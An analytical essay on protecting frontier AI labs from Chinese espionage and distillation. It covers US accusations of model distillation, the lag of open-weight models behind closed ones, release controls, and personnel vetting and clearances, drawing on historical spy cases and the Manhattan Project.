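Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. Most of the 12 came out after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, and three of them, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August 2025 or later. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates to V3 and R1, but then the period they gave is still too short. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away. These problems do not refute the main accusation, which fits the labs'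 own figures, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly who took what and when.

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central to Chinese AI development. That is weak support for the conclusion, because a company can take an enormous number of answers and still make most of its progress by other means.

The advisory also does not accuse the Chinese government of running the campaigns. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the alleged practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by Beijing. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, and found that government documents encouraged distillation but did not instruct companies to distill American models.

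### China's reply, and how much distillation explains

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a common, neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms, and said it wanted to keep a monopoly on computing power. The foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

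Most of the commerce ministry's statement defends distillation in general and does not discuss what any of the six companies did. The ministry is right that the technique is legitimate and useful, and the American agencies agree. The dispute is mainly about permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors, whereas developers who give away a model's weights often let others build on them. American companies can therefore learn from many Chinese models without breaking any terms. CyberScoop notes that authors, artists and publishers are suing the American labs, saying the labs trained on their work illegally.

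American and Chinese officials had already discussed the matter in Chengdu in July 2026. Reuters reported in November that the Americans had warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments.

One US official familiar with those talks told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters does not name any of the three, and each may favor an explanation that suits their side. Distillation may also matter more for some companies than others, since a lab with a weak model has more to gain from learning from a stronger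 model than a lab that is nearly level with it.

The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. A lab that only copied answers could follow the leading labs but would struggle to overtake them.

### The gap between closed and open models

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, measured how far open-weight models are behind closed ones in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a general index of ability. He found that the best open model on December 3 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

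The estimate depends on the measurement date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the gap grew by one day each day until December 3 because no better open model appeared.

The gap also depends on what a test measures. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, found a longer gap on tests of cybersecurity skill, where the leading open model was Z.AI's GLM-5.3. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten in its earlier tests.

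| Ability | Estimated gap | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| General | 93 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General | About 4 months on average since January | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months | Mozilla, September 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Barry, October 2026 |

Safeguards might partly explain the longer gap in cybersecurity. If a closed model refuses dangerous hacking requests, a company that wants to distill it has fewer answers to copy. But closed labs may have worked harder on cybersecurity skills, and the estimates do not separate the two explanations.

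Public tests may also understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, which would raise their models' scores without making the models equally good at new problems.

### Why a short gap does not reveal a theft

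How far a rival lab is behind the frontier depends on everything it has done and learned. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab working entirely alone would be 12 months behind. If published research saved it four months and distillation five, it would be three months behind without stealing anything. It would also be three months behind if published research saved it four months, distillation one and espionage four. Nobody outside the lab could tell the two cases apart by testing its model.

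DeepSeek's R1, for example, came out 130 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count. OpenAI had by then shown that long reasoning worked, and DeepSeek had capable engineers, who described their training method in public. Microsoft's security researchers had also seen people with alleged ties to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface in 2024, and a White House adviser said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, according to Just Security. Together these could account for the 130-day lag without a spy, though they do not rule one out.

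American companies have also trailed by short gaps. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, closer than Kimi K3 was in 2026. Meta's large data centers and its own research staff are enough to explain the result.

A long gap would not rule out spying by a rival either. A lab with stolen methods could still fall behind for lack of chips. A government with stolen weights might use them in secret, and the scores cover only public models.

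The gap is better evidence of how much a theft would be worth. If an equally good open model will appear in three months, stealing the weights of today's best public model gains a thief about three months. That could matter a great deal in a cyberattack, but it is much less than the two or so years that espionage probably saved the Soviet bomb program. As Raschka points out, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so stealing an unreleased model could gain a thief more time. The gap also understates what thieves gained if espionage is one reason it is short.

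### What release controls can stop

Governments and labs can try to close the open routes with release controls, which limit who may receive a technology or publication. The United States tried several kinds in 2026.

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most advanced models at the time. The order required Anthropic to restrict access for foreign nationals, according to *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models* (Mitchell, 2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing national security concerns. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) says that the department never explained why it had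 imposed the controls.

An order like this can stop people from collecting a model's answers for distillation while the model is unavailable, but it cannot take back answers they already have. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days before the order, and the model was available again within three weeks. The American agencies' later accusation about Kimi K3 implies that Moonshot got the data it wanted despite the interruption.

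A June executive order set up a different control, a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the framework works as a licensing requirement in practice, because the government had forced Anthropic's withdrawal and asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. The framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

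A review before release can delay public access to a dangerous ability, and so delay others from copying it through distillation. If the review excludes open models, it misses the releases that nobody can reverse. It also comes too late to protect the training methods, which the lab's staff have already known for months.

The third control came from the labs themselves. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They also said they were adding safeguards to keep their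 models from helping anyone develop similar attacks.

A rival who cannot read the unpublished methods could still find the weaknesses independently, and the statement makes that a little easier. Other researchers now know that there is something to find, that AI models can find it, and that the newer post-quantum standards do not share the problem. Complete silence might have revealed less, but silence can also be a clue, as the wartime ban on fission papers showed, and people cannot replace weak encryption if nobody warns them. The companies agreed with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027.

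| Control | What it can stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a model | New questions to that model | Answers already collected, other models |
| Review before release | Public access to a dangerous ability | Open-weight models, if the review excludes them |
| Withholding findings | Learning from a publication | Independent discovery |
| Blocking suspicious accounts | Some distillation | Accounts that look ordinary |
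| Keeping weights closed | Free copying of the model | Distillation, hiring |

None of these controls stops an insider. When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June, the weights were still on its servers, and the engineers who had built the models still knew how to build them. Export rules can bar foreign employees from a technology, but an American employee could still pass it on. Of the measures the labs announced in December, only the limits on internal access and the tighter security address this risk. They reduce the number of people who could leak the findings, but they don't make the people who still have access more trustworthy.

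Withholding a model or a discovery can also make an insider more valuable to a foreign service. A rival has little reason to recruit an engineer for something it can read in a paper or learn by questioning a public model. If a lab keeps its best model and most dangerous findings to itself, the rival has to make the same advances on its own, hack the lab or recruit an insider.

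## Would clearances and stricter vetting protect AI labs?

AI labs already vet their staff and watch for insider threats, but a private employer has access to less information than a government and may ask fewer questions. Several proposals would give the labs government help or put their researchers through something close to a security clearance. Since 1945, clearances have kept out some people with worrying backgrounds, but governments have also repeatedly cleared people who went on to spy.

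### What the labs do now

OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces," according to a Financial Times report that Constantin summarizes. The company's private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has run its corporate security since August 2025, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

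Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. It has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. The company has not published what its vetting covers or how many applicants fail it.

Reuters, not Anthropic, compiled the figure of 33 counterintelligence hires at the company in 2026, using workforce data from Revelio Labs, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). Revelio relies largely on public sources such as online profiles and job advertisements, so it could miss former intelligence officers who keep their careers off the internet. Which jobs count is also unclear, because Ma describes the 33 as working in counterintelligence, while Huxiu gave the same number for insider-threat work, which can include catching ordinary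 thieves. The increase from nine in 2024 is probably real, because the same method produced both numbers, but 33 is only a rough count.

Nvidia made 16 such hires in 2026. At AI companies, most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a risk-management company, told Reuters that there were too few experienced people to meet the demand.

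A security team must also be able to challenge the people it works for. Jensen Huang lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive in November after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board does not think company or national security secrets were compromised. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time a security professional raises concerns about a relationship, the executive may be too attached to listen.

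### What an employer may not ask or see

A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from giving lie-detector tests, though the government may test some of its contractors' staff. California employers generally cannot ask about criminal convictions before making a job offer, and they generally cannot demand access to an employee's personal social media. California law also protects employees' political activities and affiliations, so a lab there could be sued for checking whether someone had come to notice for their politics, as MI5 did with Fuchs.

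Companies cannot search some of the most useful records, such as intelligence files and government records of border crossings. Tom Lyons pointed out to the Senate that California's disclosure rules can also keep a company from commissioning a confidential check for foreign influence.

Screening workers by nationality is another legal risk. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) warns that employers generally may not hire, fire or recruit on the basis of citizenship, immigration status or national origin. Some companies have broken this rule because they misunderstood export law. General Motors, for example, had to stop requiring permanent residents to show a foreign passport as a condition of employment, according to the National Law Review. A company may not restrict a job to US citizens merely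 because the work involves export-controlled information.

An employer can still require citizenship when a law, regulation or government contract does, so a lab could lawfully require it for a job that needed a clearance. People on temporary work visas also have less protection against citizenship discrimination than permanent residents do. But a lab that decided on its own to stop hiring Chinese researchers would risk a lawsuit for national-origin discrimination, even if it sincerely feared espionage.

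### How Britain and the United States tightened vetting

Before Fuchs confessed, Britain mostly relied on what officials later called negative vetting. MI5 searched its files, and a person passed if it found nothing serious against them. After Fuchs was convicted, and under pressure from American officials who controlled the atomic cooperation Britain wanted, the government introduced positive vetting, which required the department to satisfy itself that the person was reliable. From the early 1950s, candidates for the most secret posts filled in a questionnaire and named referees, and investigators inquired into their character and circumstances.

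Positive vetting would have given officials more reason to examine Fuchs's Communist past. But it did not stop Geoffrey Prime, who offered to spy for the Soviet Union in 1968 while in the Royal Air Force. He then joined GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and passed positive vetting more than once. He spied until he resigned in 1977. The authorities found out only in 1982, after police arrested him for sexual attacks on girls and his wife told them about his spying equipment.

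The United States put its atomic clearances into law sooner. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the FBI to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of officials and private contractors' employees who would see restricted atomic data. There were so many cases that in 1952 Congress moved most of them from the FBI to the Civil Service Commission.

The clearance system's most famous decision, the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 revocation of Robert Oppenheimer's clearance, was probably a mistake. The commission acted largely because of associations that General Groves had known about when he approved Oppenheimer in 1943. Nobody has shown that Oppenheimer passed secrets to the Soviet Union, and in 2022 the Department of Energy voided the decision because the process had been flawed. The Navy, by contrast, decided a security review in favor of Oscar Seborer, who had spied for the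 Soviet Union.

### Cleared people who spied or leaked

| Person | Position | What vetting found or missed | How the authorities identified the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames | CIA officer, spied from 1985 to 1994 | He passed two polygraphs while spying | A long search for a mole, including his bank records |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI agent, spied on and off from 1979 to 2001 | The FBI never gave him a polygraph | A file bought from a former Soviet intelligence officer |
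| Ana Montes | Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, spied for Cuba from 1985 to 2001 | She had agreed to help Cuba before she was hired, and later passed a polygraph | Intelligence about a Cuban agent, matched to a colleague's earlier suspicion |
| Edward Snowden | National Security Agency contractor, leaked files in 2013 | He passed a reinvestigation in 2011 | He named himself |

All four held Top Secret clearances. Ames sold the names of Soviet citizens secretly working for the United States, and the Soviet Union executed at least ten of them. He bought a house for $540,000 in cash on a government salary. His colleagues noticed his spending and his drinking, but for years nobody at the CIA connected these signs. Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a superior in 1990 that he suspected Hanssen, and the FBI did not follow it up.

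Snowden belongs in the table as a leaker because he gave documents to journalists. US prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, but he has never stood trial. The Justice Department later sued USIS, the company that carried out his 2011 clearance reinvestigation, for allegedly submitting at least 665,000 other background investigations without finishing the required review. A clearance system can therefore be less strict than its rules suggest, especially when the government pays contractors by volume.

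A fair test of clearances would compare these famous failures with all the cases in which clearances worked. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), a report from the Defense Department's personnel security research center, counts 209 Americans involved in espionage-related offenses between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. Millions of people held clearances during that period. Even if investigators missed nine spies for every one they caught, very few cleared people would have become spies.

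Supporters of clearances can fairly cite that low rate, but it does not show how much the clearances contributed, because most people would not spy for a foreign country even without being investigated. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give secrets to a random group of rejected applicants and see how many passed them on, which no government would allow.

An earlier study by the same center, covering 150 American spies between 1947 and 2001, found that nearly two-thirds had volunteered. About a quarter went through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they began spying. If a crisis can turn a reliable employee into a spy, a check at hiring comes too early to catch it. Continuous vetting is a reasonable response, but a divorce is not strong evidence of spying, because many loyal employees get divorced too.

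### Chinese espionage at the weapons laboratories

The closest precedent for a cleared AI lab is an American nuclear weapons laboratory, where scientists do advanced research behind fences and hold clearances. Some have still passed secrets to China. In 1985, Peter Lee, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos and Livermore, gave Chinese scientists classified information about using lasers to simulate nuclear explosions. He pleaded guilty in 1997, and a judge sentenced him to a year in a halfway house.

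In 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. US intelligence agencies judged that espionage had probably accelerated China's program, but said that China had also learned from conferences, publications, contacts with foreign scientists and its own work. They said nobody could determine how much each had contributed.

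Investigators looking for the source of the leak focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American at Los Alamos. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling classified information but never with espionage, and he spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologized for how the government had treated him. Lee had copied sensitive files to computer tapes, a serious breach of the rules, but the government did not show that he had given them to China. The weapon information that prompted the inquiry had also gone to hundreds of other addresses, so the leak may not have come from Los Alamos.

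Clearances do not keep scientists from leaving, either. The intelligence company Strider reported in 2022 that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos returned to China to do research between 1987 and 2021. Many had been visitors or postdoctoral researchers on unclassified work. Moving home is not espionage, but they took their skills with them, as a departing AI researcher would.

### Clearance files and cleared people as targets

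A clearance system collects information that a foreign intelligence service would want about potential recruits, including their debts and foreign relatives. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, some of whom were not applicants but their relatives or housemates. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. US officials attributed the theft to China, which denied that its government was responsible.

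If AI labs collected similar files on their researchers, the files would need to be protected at least as well as the model weights. Stolen weights would be out of date within a year or two, but records of a researcher's fingerprints and family would stay useful for decades because the researcher cannot change either.

A clearance also gives foreign intelligence services a reason to approach its holder, even after the person leaves government. *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) describes a network of fake companies that sought out former federal employees. Analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, judged that the network was probably tied to China. One of the companies offered a former senior State Department official money for an analysis of US plans for Venezuela, weeks before an American operation captured the country's president.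 The official said, "They knew their target well here." AI labs that recruit from the intelligence agencies are hiring people whom foreign services already have reason to pursue.

### The arithmetic of looking for a few spies

Even a good test for something rare gives mostly false alarms. The National Research Council gave an example in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a study that the Department of Energy commissioned after the uproar over Los Alamos. In the example, 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, take a polygraph more accurate than the evidence suggested real ones were.

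| How examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| To avoid most false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

At the first setting, only one in 200 people who failed would be a spy. At the second, about one in 20 would be, but eight of the ten spies would pass and keep their access, and their employer might then trust them more. The council concluded that polygraph screening was too inaccurate to rely on for detecting spies in the weapons laboratories.

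Background investigations have the same problem. If a fraction p of the staff are spies, a check flags a fraction d of the spies, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of everyone else, then the chance that a flagged person is a spy is

pd ÷ [pd + (1 − p)f].

Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of them spies, and uses a check that flags 80 percent of spies and 5 percent of loyal staff. The check would flag four spies and about 250 loyal employees, so the chance that a flagged employee is a spy would be about 1.6 percent. Firing everyone flagged would remove about a twentieth of the workforce and still leave one spy.

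The usual reply is that labs should investigate flagged employees further instead of firing them. A second check of the 254 people, as accurate as the first and independent of it, would still flag about three spies and a dozen loyal employees, few enough for investigators to interview. In practice, the second check would rarely be independent. A questionnaire, a financial review and an interview would all raise the same concern about an engineer with parents in Shanghai, so one innocent fact could count against the engineer three times.

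Vetting a small group is also easier. If only 100 people at the lab could copy the weights, the check would wrongly flag about five of them, and the lab could investigate each case or move the person to other work. This is a strong argument for limiting access first and vetting afterward. That approach works less well for algorithmic secrets, because many more people need to know them.

### A government-backed project

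Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who believe China has already penetrated the labs, want the United States to be ready to move the most sensitive research into a national project. They suggest that the Department of Energy oversee the project's security and chain of command while the labs do the technical work. Most of the officials and specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run such fast-moving research. The project would build new facilities far from cities, where eavesdropping is harder, and counterintelligence officers would disrupt foreign operations against it.

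Staff would answer detailed questions about relatives and travel. The project would monitor their communications and might inspect their personal phones and laptops. The Harrises accept that such measures would slow research and annoy researchers, but think many of the best would join anyway because they consider the work a calling. That may be true of researchers who share the Harrises' fear of losing a race to China, but nobody has tested whether it is true of others.

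The Harrises favor faster checks by private companies over the ordinary clearance process. An executive order would recognize the results and let labs hire and fire based on them. Security professionals told the Harrises that the ordinary process was too slow and ignored useful information, including public records in foreign languages and data that advertisers collect from phones. One expert said that a criminal record in one county could go unnoticed when a person moved across the country. To bring in foreign researchers, the Harrises would expand the Limited Access Authorization, the existing way to give a noncitizen access to some classified information.

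Their main reason for intrusive checks is the risk of coercion. According to intelligence professionals they interviewed, Chinese officials may start by limiting a relative's medical care or career and go as far as imprisonment. A former national security executive told them that when a Berkeley dormitory lost power, its Chinese students panicked because they would miss a required check-in. The story is anonymous and at least secondhand, so it is weak evidence of how common such control is. Still, it points to a gap in any loyalty test, because an employee could pass honestly and come under pressure a year later.

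A lab can help an employee who is being coerced through relatives if the employee tells someone. People are less likely to speak up if they expect to lose their jobs for having vulnerable relatives, so a vetting program that punished family ties could make coercion harder to discover.

The Harrises also describe a weakness that clearances would not fix. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the company left a known security flaw open for months, and that any employee could have used it to copy model weights from the company's servers without detection. If that is true, OpenAI could have protected itself better by fixing the flaw than by vetting every employee.

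### Help from the government

In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies to secure the country's most advanced AI technology. The partnerships "may include" threat intelligence, joint tests of the labs' defenses, better protection for data centers and help with personnel vetting, but the memorandum does not order the agencies to vet anyone. It also gives companies no legal right to help and provides no money.

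The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed that the government make federal assistance for advanced AI data centers conditional on adequate security (IFP, 2025). It also wanted the government to directly help the data centers' builders and users screen and monitor personnel. A company that wanted the assistance would then have a reason to accept the checks.

*Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, while some executives say the assistance is often one-sided. A vetting partnership would depend on agencies giving companies useful information about specific people, which they may be reluctant to do if it would expose a source.

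### Vetting by risk

Khawam and Schnabel propose in Just Security that labs keep foreign staff but vet some of them more closely. Their proposal builds on the export rules for showing controlled technology to foreign staff. Defense and chip companies comply with these rules by writing technology control plans, which set out who may see what and include security measures, training and personnel screening. Under the proposal, each lab would write its own plan and vet employees according to what they can access.

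| Employee's access | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Most staff | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests for weapons and hacking risks | A review of substantial contacts with certain countries |
| Raw model weights, or the power to disable safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, standards like those for clearances, and continuous vetting |

Questions for the middle group would cover regular travel to the countries of concern, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. Existing rules for military technology take a similar approach in some cases, and under them nationality alone does not rule a person out.

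Government help could ease the problem with California law. An agency would keep any sensitive intelligence and send the lab only a recommendation about access, so the lab would have no report to disclose. Khawam and Schnabel also suggest that Congress override the state's disclosure rules for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. But an employee could lose access because of a secret accusation and have no way to correct a mistake. People refused an ordinary clearance usually get a statement of reasons and a chance to appeal, and a partnership with the labs would need similar protections.

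Because the plan grew out of export law, it is better suited to protecting weights and dangerous test results than algorithmic secrets. A researcher who knows how to train the next model might never handle raw weights and so might avoid the strictest vetting. Export rules would not cover an American citizen with the same knowledge at all, although a lab could still apply the same tiers to everyone.

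Licenses would remain a problem for Chinese researchers. Export rules make exceptions for nationals of some partner countries, but Khawam and Schnabel say no comparable exception covers China. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. Separate rules for military technology set a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals, so labs might have to keep them out of some weapons-related tests altogether.

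### Barring foreign staff

According to Just Security, The Information reported that Trump administration officials had floated going further by barring foreign employees at American labs from access to frontier models, but that industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order. A week after NSPM-11, the export order against Anthropic briefly had that effect at the company. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) noted that the order applied to Anthropic's own employees, many of whom were foreign.

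A bar would be simple and fast, and no investigator would have to guess who might be disloyal. It would also remove some people whom a foreign government could threaten through their families. But it would treat a large group as suspects to exclude what may be a handful of spies, and it would miss any spies who are citizens. Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and George Koval were born in the United States. Ames, Hanssen, Montes and Snowden were also Americans.

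The excluded researchers would also take their knowledge of the labs' methods with them. Some would find jobs abroad, perhaps at Chinese labs that are already recruiting, and could work there openly. A bar meant to keep these methods from China might therefore help China acquire them.

### What the costs would be

Nobody has published the share of frontier lab staff who are foreign nationals. The Georgetown estimate of about 70 percent for leading US-based researchers includes many citizens. A senior researcher at one lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of its researchers were foreign-born, a group that also includes naturalized Americans. Just Security reports that the Global AI Talent Tracker found that 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. These researchers work in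 many countries, but the figure suggests how many of them a rule against Chinese nationals could prevent labs from hiring.

LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how the government could bring in technical experts during a crisis, likewise found that the citizenship rule for clearances excludes many AI specialists. The Limited Access Authorization could admit some of them. But for a researcher who left Beijing three years ago, most of the required ten-year record is in China, where American investigators cannot easily check it.

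Clearances would cause long delays even for citizens. A Top Secret clearance takes 243 days, so a lab that hired 600 researchers a year and let none of them start until they were cleared would have about 400 waiting at any time. The best open-weight model trails the best public closed one by about three months, so some of the secrets a new researcher was waiting to see would be out of date by the end of the eight-month wait.

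A lab could shorten the wait with interim clearances or give new staff less sensitive work while they wait. If it cleared only the 30 people a year who joined its most sensitive teams, about 20 would be waiting at any time, which a large company could manage. The burden of clearances therefore depends heavily on how many jobs need them. Requiring them for fewer jobs would also mean losing less foreign talent, but the most sensitive jobs may be the ones for which a lab most wants a particular person.

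### The China Initiative

The Justice Department's China Initiative is a warning that a search for spies can mistreat innocent people. The department began it in November 2018 to counter trade-secret theft and other economic espionage, but soon charged academics with hiding Chinese funding or affiliations. MIT Technology Review examined 77 cases in 2021 and found that only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter had been convicted, partly because many were in China or had not yet come to trial.

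Several prosecutions of academics failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021 after a jury deadlocked. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022, a year after arresting him. Matthew Olsen, the Justice Department's head of national security, ended the China Initiative the next month. He said he had found no sign that bias had driven decisions to prosecute, but that grouping the cases together had created a harmful perception of bias.

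*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 1,304 Chinese-American scientists, found that 42 percent were afraid to conduct research in the United States and 61 percent had thought about leaving. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and those who thought about leaving may not have left. But even a few departures could outweigh the benefit of cases that uncovered no espionage.

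Defenders of the initiative can point to real spies. In 2021 an Ohio jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology. The FBI caught him because GE Aviation cooperated when one of its engineers came under suspicion. Investigators used the engineer to lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him. They followed evidence that a spy had approached an employee, and did not need to presume that other engineers with Chinese backgrounds were disloyal.

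### Checking facts before judging loyalty

Vetting can verify an applicant's name, degree and past jobs more reliably than it can predict whether they will betray their employer. Anthropic has disclosed that people using false identities apply for its jobs, so better identity checks would address a known threat. They would also raise far fewer false alarms than judgments of loyalty do, because most honest applicants can prove who they are.

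Regular searches of Chinese business records and news might have revealed Linwei Ding's company months before Google learned of it. After hiring, a lab could run such searches on everyone with access to its most valuable secrets, whatever their nationality, and require them to report outside work and foreign job offers.

This would not have exposed Fuchs in 1947, when he had no second job to discover and had stopped meeting his contacts. Against someone like him, a lab would have to rely on limiting what one person can learn and noticing unusual copying. It might still need luck, or an intelligence agency that had read the other side's messages.

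## Where the historical comparison holds and where it fails

Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project even though the Army guarded it more heavily than any company guards an AI lab. This does not prove that foreign spies are inside the labs too, because weaker security leads to more spying only if other conditions are roughly equal, and several conditions differ between the two cases.

### What the argument takes for granted

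The comparison with the Manhattan Project holds only if a foreign state is trying as hard to get the labs' secrets as the Soviet Union tried to get the bomb's, people inside the labs are as willing to help as some Manhattan Project workers were, and those people have access to secrets worth stealing.

The comparison is safest when it concerns how much information staff can access. Oppenheimer let his staff read any document that would help their work, and OpenAI reportedly keeps most of its code in a single repository. Model weights are the exception, because a lab can restrict them from most of its researchers, whereas nobody at Los Alamos could have hidden the idea of implosion from the people building the bomb.

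There is also good evidence that foreign states are trying to spy on AI companies. The National Security Agency said in December that foreign intelligence services are "actively targeting" them (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency intercepts foreign communications, so it is better placed to know this than a former lab employee, though its statement is about attempts, not successes. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites a former FBI director's remark that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours, but those cases cover all kinds of targets, not only AI.

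The Soviet effort was also less formidable than its results suggest. The KGB lost track of Fuchs for months and had so few couriers that it sent Harry Gold to meet two spies on one trip. Today's most capable cyber-espionage organizations have more than 1,000 staff, according to AI Frontiers. But a modern rival also has alternatives to spying that the Soviet Union lacked. It can query the labs' products, hire their former employees and download good models for free, so it may spy less even if it wants the technology just as much.

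The willingness of insiders is the most doubtful assumption, because the belief that moved most of the atomic spies has largely disappeared.

The labs also have some protection against espionage. In March 1945 the intelligence and security office at Los Alamos had 35 people, not counting the military police at the gates. Anthropic made 33 counterintelligence hires in 2026 alone, according to a count reported by Ma. However, the Los Alamos office could read everyone's mail, a power Anthropic's staff do not have.

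### The two cases compared

| | Manhattan Project | Frontier AI labs | Effect on the labs' risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | The Army could censor mail, restrict travel and reassign soldiers | A company can monitor its own systems, and dismiss or sue | Raises it |
| Isolation | A closed town in New Mexico | Offices in large cities | Raises it |
| Workforce | About 125,000 at the peak, most of whom knew little | Thousands, many of whom know a lot | Unclear |
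| Motives | Mostly Communist belief | Money, coercion, national loyalty, belief in openness | Probably lowers it |
| Remote theft | Almost impossible | Possible from another country | Raises it |
| Detection | Informants, surveillance and, later, decrypted cables | File logs and automatic alerts as well | Lowers it for weights, less for ideas |
| Rival's own ability | Strong physicists, little uranium, years behind | Strong labs, fewer advanced chips, months behind | Lowers the value of most thefts |

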